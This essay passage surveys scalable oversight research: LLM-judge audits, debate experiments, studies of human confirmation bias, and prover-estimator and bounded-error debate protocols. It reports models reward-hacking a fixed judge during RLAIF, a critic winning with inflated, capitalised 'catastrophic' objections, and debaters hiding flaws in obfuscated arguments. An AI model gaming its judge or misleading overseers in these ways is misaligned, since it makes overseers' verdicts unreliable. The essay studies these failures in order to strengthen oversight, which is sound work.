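A random sample is hard to get because experts can settle only some items, and those are probably easier for the judge too. Suppose nobody can check a tenth of the items, so the developer draws her 300 from the other nine tenths and finds no errors. Her 1% limit applies only to the items she could have drawn. The rest could all be wrong, so the limit for the whole set is about 11%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased when a judge performs unevenly across the test set, and offers a correction that allows different error rates for different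 groups of items. The correction helps only with groups that contain some known answers.

### Stretching an audit with a fallible judge

Known answers are expensive, so a developer who wants to estimate how often a new model is right may want to use a language-model judge and fewer known answers. The judge scores thousands of the model's answers, and an expert scores a few hundred of the same ones. The judge's average score on the shared answers minus the expert's is an estimate of the judge's bias. The developer subtracts this estimate from the judge's average score on all the answers.

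The method's value depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n known answers give at most the precision that n/(1 − r²) known answers would give without the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method can beat this if it treats the scores as a black box. They also prove that r² is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are, so the judge can at best halve the number of known answers needed.

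For example, suppose the model gets 5% of its answers wrong and the judge gets 5% of its verdicts wrong. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, all its errors are then rejections of right answers, so half of its rejections are mistakes. In that case, 100 known answers combined with the judge's verdicts are as useful as 190 known answers alone. Gains in practice were usually smaller. On MMLU and a set of chatbot comparisons, the judge less than doubled the effective number of known answers, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

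Without known answers, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. If the judge's own answers serve as the key, those extra correct answers are marked as errors, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to crowdworkers whose majority is less accurate than the model. It doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a sudoku puzzle. Developers who can find such checks should use them, but people usually turn to weak judges because they don't have any.

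### Dropping or escalating uncertain items

An audit estimates how many labels are wrong, but it doesn't correct those outside the audited sample. To improve the labels, a developer could drop the items her judges disagree on or have experts relabel them.

The accuracy figures in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* imply that the nine judges were unanimous on about 320 of the 1,000 items, and that the majority was wrong on about 29 of those and 251 of the rest. If experts had correctly relabelled every item without a unanimous verdict, errors would have fallen by about 90%, from 280 to 29, but the experts would have had to label more than two thirds of the items. Dropping those items instead would have required no expert time, but 9% of the remaining labels would have been wrong and few of the harder items would have been left.

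No rule based on disagreement can find the remaining 29 errors, because the judges agreed on those items. Training a model against the same judges would probably produce more such errors, since it rewards wrong answers that every judge accepts. But an expert who checked 50 random unanimous items would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 29. A developer should therefore reserve some of her experts' time for checking unanimous labels.

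Letting judges abstain can also distort comparisons between models if a judge's tendency to abstain is related to how well the model did, as Dorner and colleagues note. If a judge abstains mostly on hard questions that only the better model answers correctly, that model loses credit for those answers.

### Can debate make each verdict better?

Audits and escalation leave the judge as fallible as before. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to improve the judge's verdict on each item. One model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend. Repeating the vote can't raise a judge's competence on a misleading item, but if debate raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, repeated votes would start to correct mistakes on that item instead of confirming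 them.

Early results were mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with models that are now long outdated. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. But consultancy is easy to beat, because half the time the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer. Compared with the harder baseline of a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, but helped little or not at all when everyone had the same information.

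The same study also tested letting the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use chatbots. The judge was then about as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one, so its verdicts had a J of about zero. When an opponent argued back, the judge accepted fewer of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

### When does a critic help?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when debate works, using newer models. A *proposer* solves a programming or logic problem, and a *critic* from the same developer as the proposer says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems. The table shows the judges' macro-F1 scores, which average how well they identify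 correct answers and how well they identify wrong ones, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Solution only | With proposer's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
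| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat the proposer's one-sided defence in five of the eight cases, but it clearly helped in only four when compared with a judge who sees only the solution. In the fifth, the gpt-oss models on mathematics, the critic only undid the harm the proposer's defence had caused. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

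In the first paper, which covers the code and logic tasks, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, neither condition held. Without a critic, the smaller gpt-oss model checked the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had written.

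Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because a model can learn to produce whatever wrong answers its judge accepts.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate because it penalises judges who accept nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating Youden's J, which was also higher for debate than for one-sided defence in all five cases. The gains implied by their figures are 0.12 to 0.29, which is large for judges of this kind. The commenter also objected that the experiment tests a grader with an assistant more than it tests debate, because a critic who is free to agree with the proposer isn't really an opponent.

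On the code problems, judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. The larger Qwen judge had a recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall for the other two judges fell from 0.90 to 0.56 and from 0.78 to 0.52. Critics probably fail on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. But where debate helped, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, and the researchers suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it.

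If the judge relies on the critic, debate replaces the judge's mistakes with the critic's. This helps when the critic is more accurate, but the remaining mistakes are no more random than before. Additional judges who read the same misleading critique would probably repeat its error, and a critic trained on data similar to the proposer's may overlook the same flaws.

### Training the debaters

Elasky and colleagues only measured verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) used verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One model solved competition-style mathematics problems as "Alice" and argued as "Bob" that Alice's solutions were wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used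 the true answers only to measure the results.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes that accepted it, and Bob's was the remainder. The judge also voted eight times in a comparison run without Bob, so that run directly tested whether averaging protects against a model that trains on the result, and it didn't. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth.

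With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as informative as at the start, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the true answers set the rewards, so debate recovered 45% of the gap between those two. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge sooner, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique made up for this.

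Some of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. In a simple model of training, like the earlier one with three kinds of answer, slower learning delays the peak but doesn't raise it. So the higher peak is better evidence for debate than the long plateau is.

Bob exploited the judge too. When the researchers did not limit the length of his critiques, the critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Accuracy then collapsed. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even the short critiques contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. They worry that a word limit may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle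 mistake.

Kenton and colleagues describe another recent experiment in which accuracy rose during debate training, but the critic still learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to easier problems, which the models could mostly solve and judge from the start. So debate can keep a weak judge useful for longer, but only if the developer balances the contest, and she may need known answers to check whether she has succeeded. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise expect people to design the rules and audit the results while models do the judging.

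### People who check a model they trust

Debate also has to work for human judges if people are to make the final decision. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler situation, in which people check the answers of a model they know is usually right. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave their own estimate and then saw an answer from GPT-4, an old model that was right on 75% of the questions. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

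After their research, the participants were right on about 74% of the questions. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value, but it rarely exposed a mistake.

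Half the participants also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. This group did no better, with an accuracy of 73%. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On the factual questions, people did best when they exchanged no messages with the model, and did worse as conversations grew longer. They may have succeeded largely by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy provides no oversight when the questions are too hard for people to know any of the answers.

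The study covers laypeople and does not test a full debate. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from an older model. Those who also read one argument for each side were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only talked to the model and 75% for the model alone. Still, the results suggest that a panel of people who have all seen the same model's answer will share that model's mistakes, and that experts who audit labels should write down their own answer before they see the label.

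### Breaking a question into smaller ones

A judge who can't assess a long argument may be able to assess one step of it. In the recursive form of debate, Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob picks the one he thinks is false. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to assess. For example, a judge who doesn't understand a large change to a program could still check which version of a library the program uses, if that is the only point left in dispute.

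This fails when Bob knows that a mistake exists but can't find it, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it isn't, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob has to challenge a range at random, and he will almost always pick one where Alice is right.

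*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. He now only has to give a probability for each smaller claim, rather than find the mistake. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right about the direction. If one of ten ranges contains a factor, Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't gain by correcting him. The paper proves that an honest Bob can compete with Alice in this way, with effort comparable to hers.

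The price is that Bob can now defeat some correct arguments by expressing a little doubt about every step. If an argument has 100 steps and fails when any one of them is false, a 1% doubt about each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, in which small doubts about the steps cause only small doubts about the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies could turn out to be flawed before the majority changed. (The original paper defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.)

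To make an argument stable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use majority voting. For every verdict the argument needs, Alice finds many independent pieces of evidence, and the majority decides. If each piece is right with probability two thirds, regardless of whether the others are right, Hoeffding's bound puts the chance of a wrong majority below 1% with 83 pieces and below one in a million with 249. So the method depends on independence, as Condorcet's theorem does.

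They warn that nobody can verify this independence by questioning the judge. The judge gives a verdict on each piece of evidence, and would give 83 matching verdicts whether the pieces were independent and sound or all relied on the same false assumption. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where the evidence came from, for example whether 83 studies used the same faulty instrument. The debaters could argue about that too, but the judge would then have to decide whether those new arguments were independent. The authors leave the problem open.

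A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, describes a blind spot in evidence like the one judges can share. If a hidden flaw makes all the evidence wrong at once with probability η, and every piece is otherwise right, the majority is also wrong with probability η, however many pieces there are. Checking the error rate of single pieces reveals nothing unusual. For example, if each piece is right two thirds of the time, the majority is wrong a third of the time, whether there are 83 pieces or a million.

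The note is right about this but wrong to call it the worst case. A flaw that ruins only a random half of the pieces, plus one, still makes the majority wrong, and it can occur almost twice as often as a flaw that ruins them all without raising any single piece's error rate. The majority can then be wrong with a probability of nearly 2η, which for these pieces is two thirds. The note also suggests estimating the correlation between errors from past debates and not trusting a majority when it is too high. This seems sensible, but it requires past debates with known outcomes and a prover that behaves as it did before.

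### A judge with a limited share of mistakes

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving assumes only that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The mistakes don't have to be random or independent.

The protocol handles this uncertainty by letting Bob choose where the judge errs. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of the questions. Whenever the judge is asked a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives the most damaging set of mistakes of that size. Such an argument also survives the mistakes the judge actually makes, wherever they are. Real debaters have limits, and Irving is less sure what the protocol guarantees for them.

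A written list of marked questions would be impossibly long, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate. The copy answers whether Bob would mark any given question, and the developer can test it on random questions to make sure it doesn't mark too many. But Bob would have to think through much of the debate in advance.

A more serious problem is that the share depends on which questions are asked. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer a debate towards strange questions that hardly anyone would otherwise ask, and people could be wrong on nearly all of those. This is another way optimisation against a judge can make an earlier error rate irrelevant. A developer can see which questions her debaters ask, but she would still have to assume that people are usually right about them.

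Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. A related comment gives an example where the protocol seems too strict. Suppose the debate is about whether one program ever stops, and the judge can answer such questions about any program. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs are relevant to this one, so if Bob can choose his rule after hearing the topic, he can mark every relevant question, and Alice can't use the judge at all.

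One reply to Dai was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, so a developer who knows which distribution of questions matters could use those answers to roughly estimate ε. This amounts to another audit. If such a team checked 300 of the judge's verdicts on questions that trained debaters ask and found no mistakes, the rule of three would support an upper bound of about 1% on ε. Relying on that bound would require that the team not share the judge's blind spots and that the debaters keep asking similar questions.

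The other reply was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Its author admitted that this isn't a great solution. It finds the highest error rate at which the system can still make progress, which may be lower than the judge's actual error rate. If progress stops above 2% and the judge is wrong on 5% of the questions, the developer would set ε at about 2%, and the protocol would guarantee nothing.
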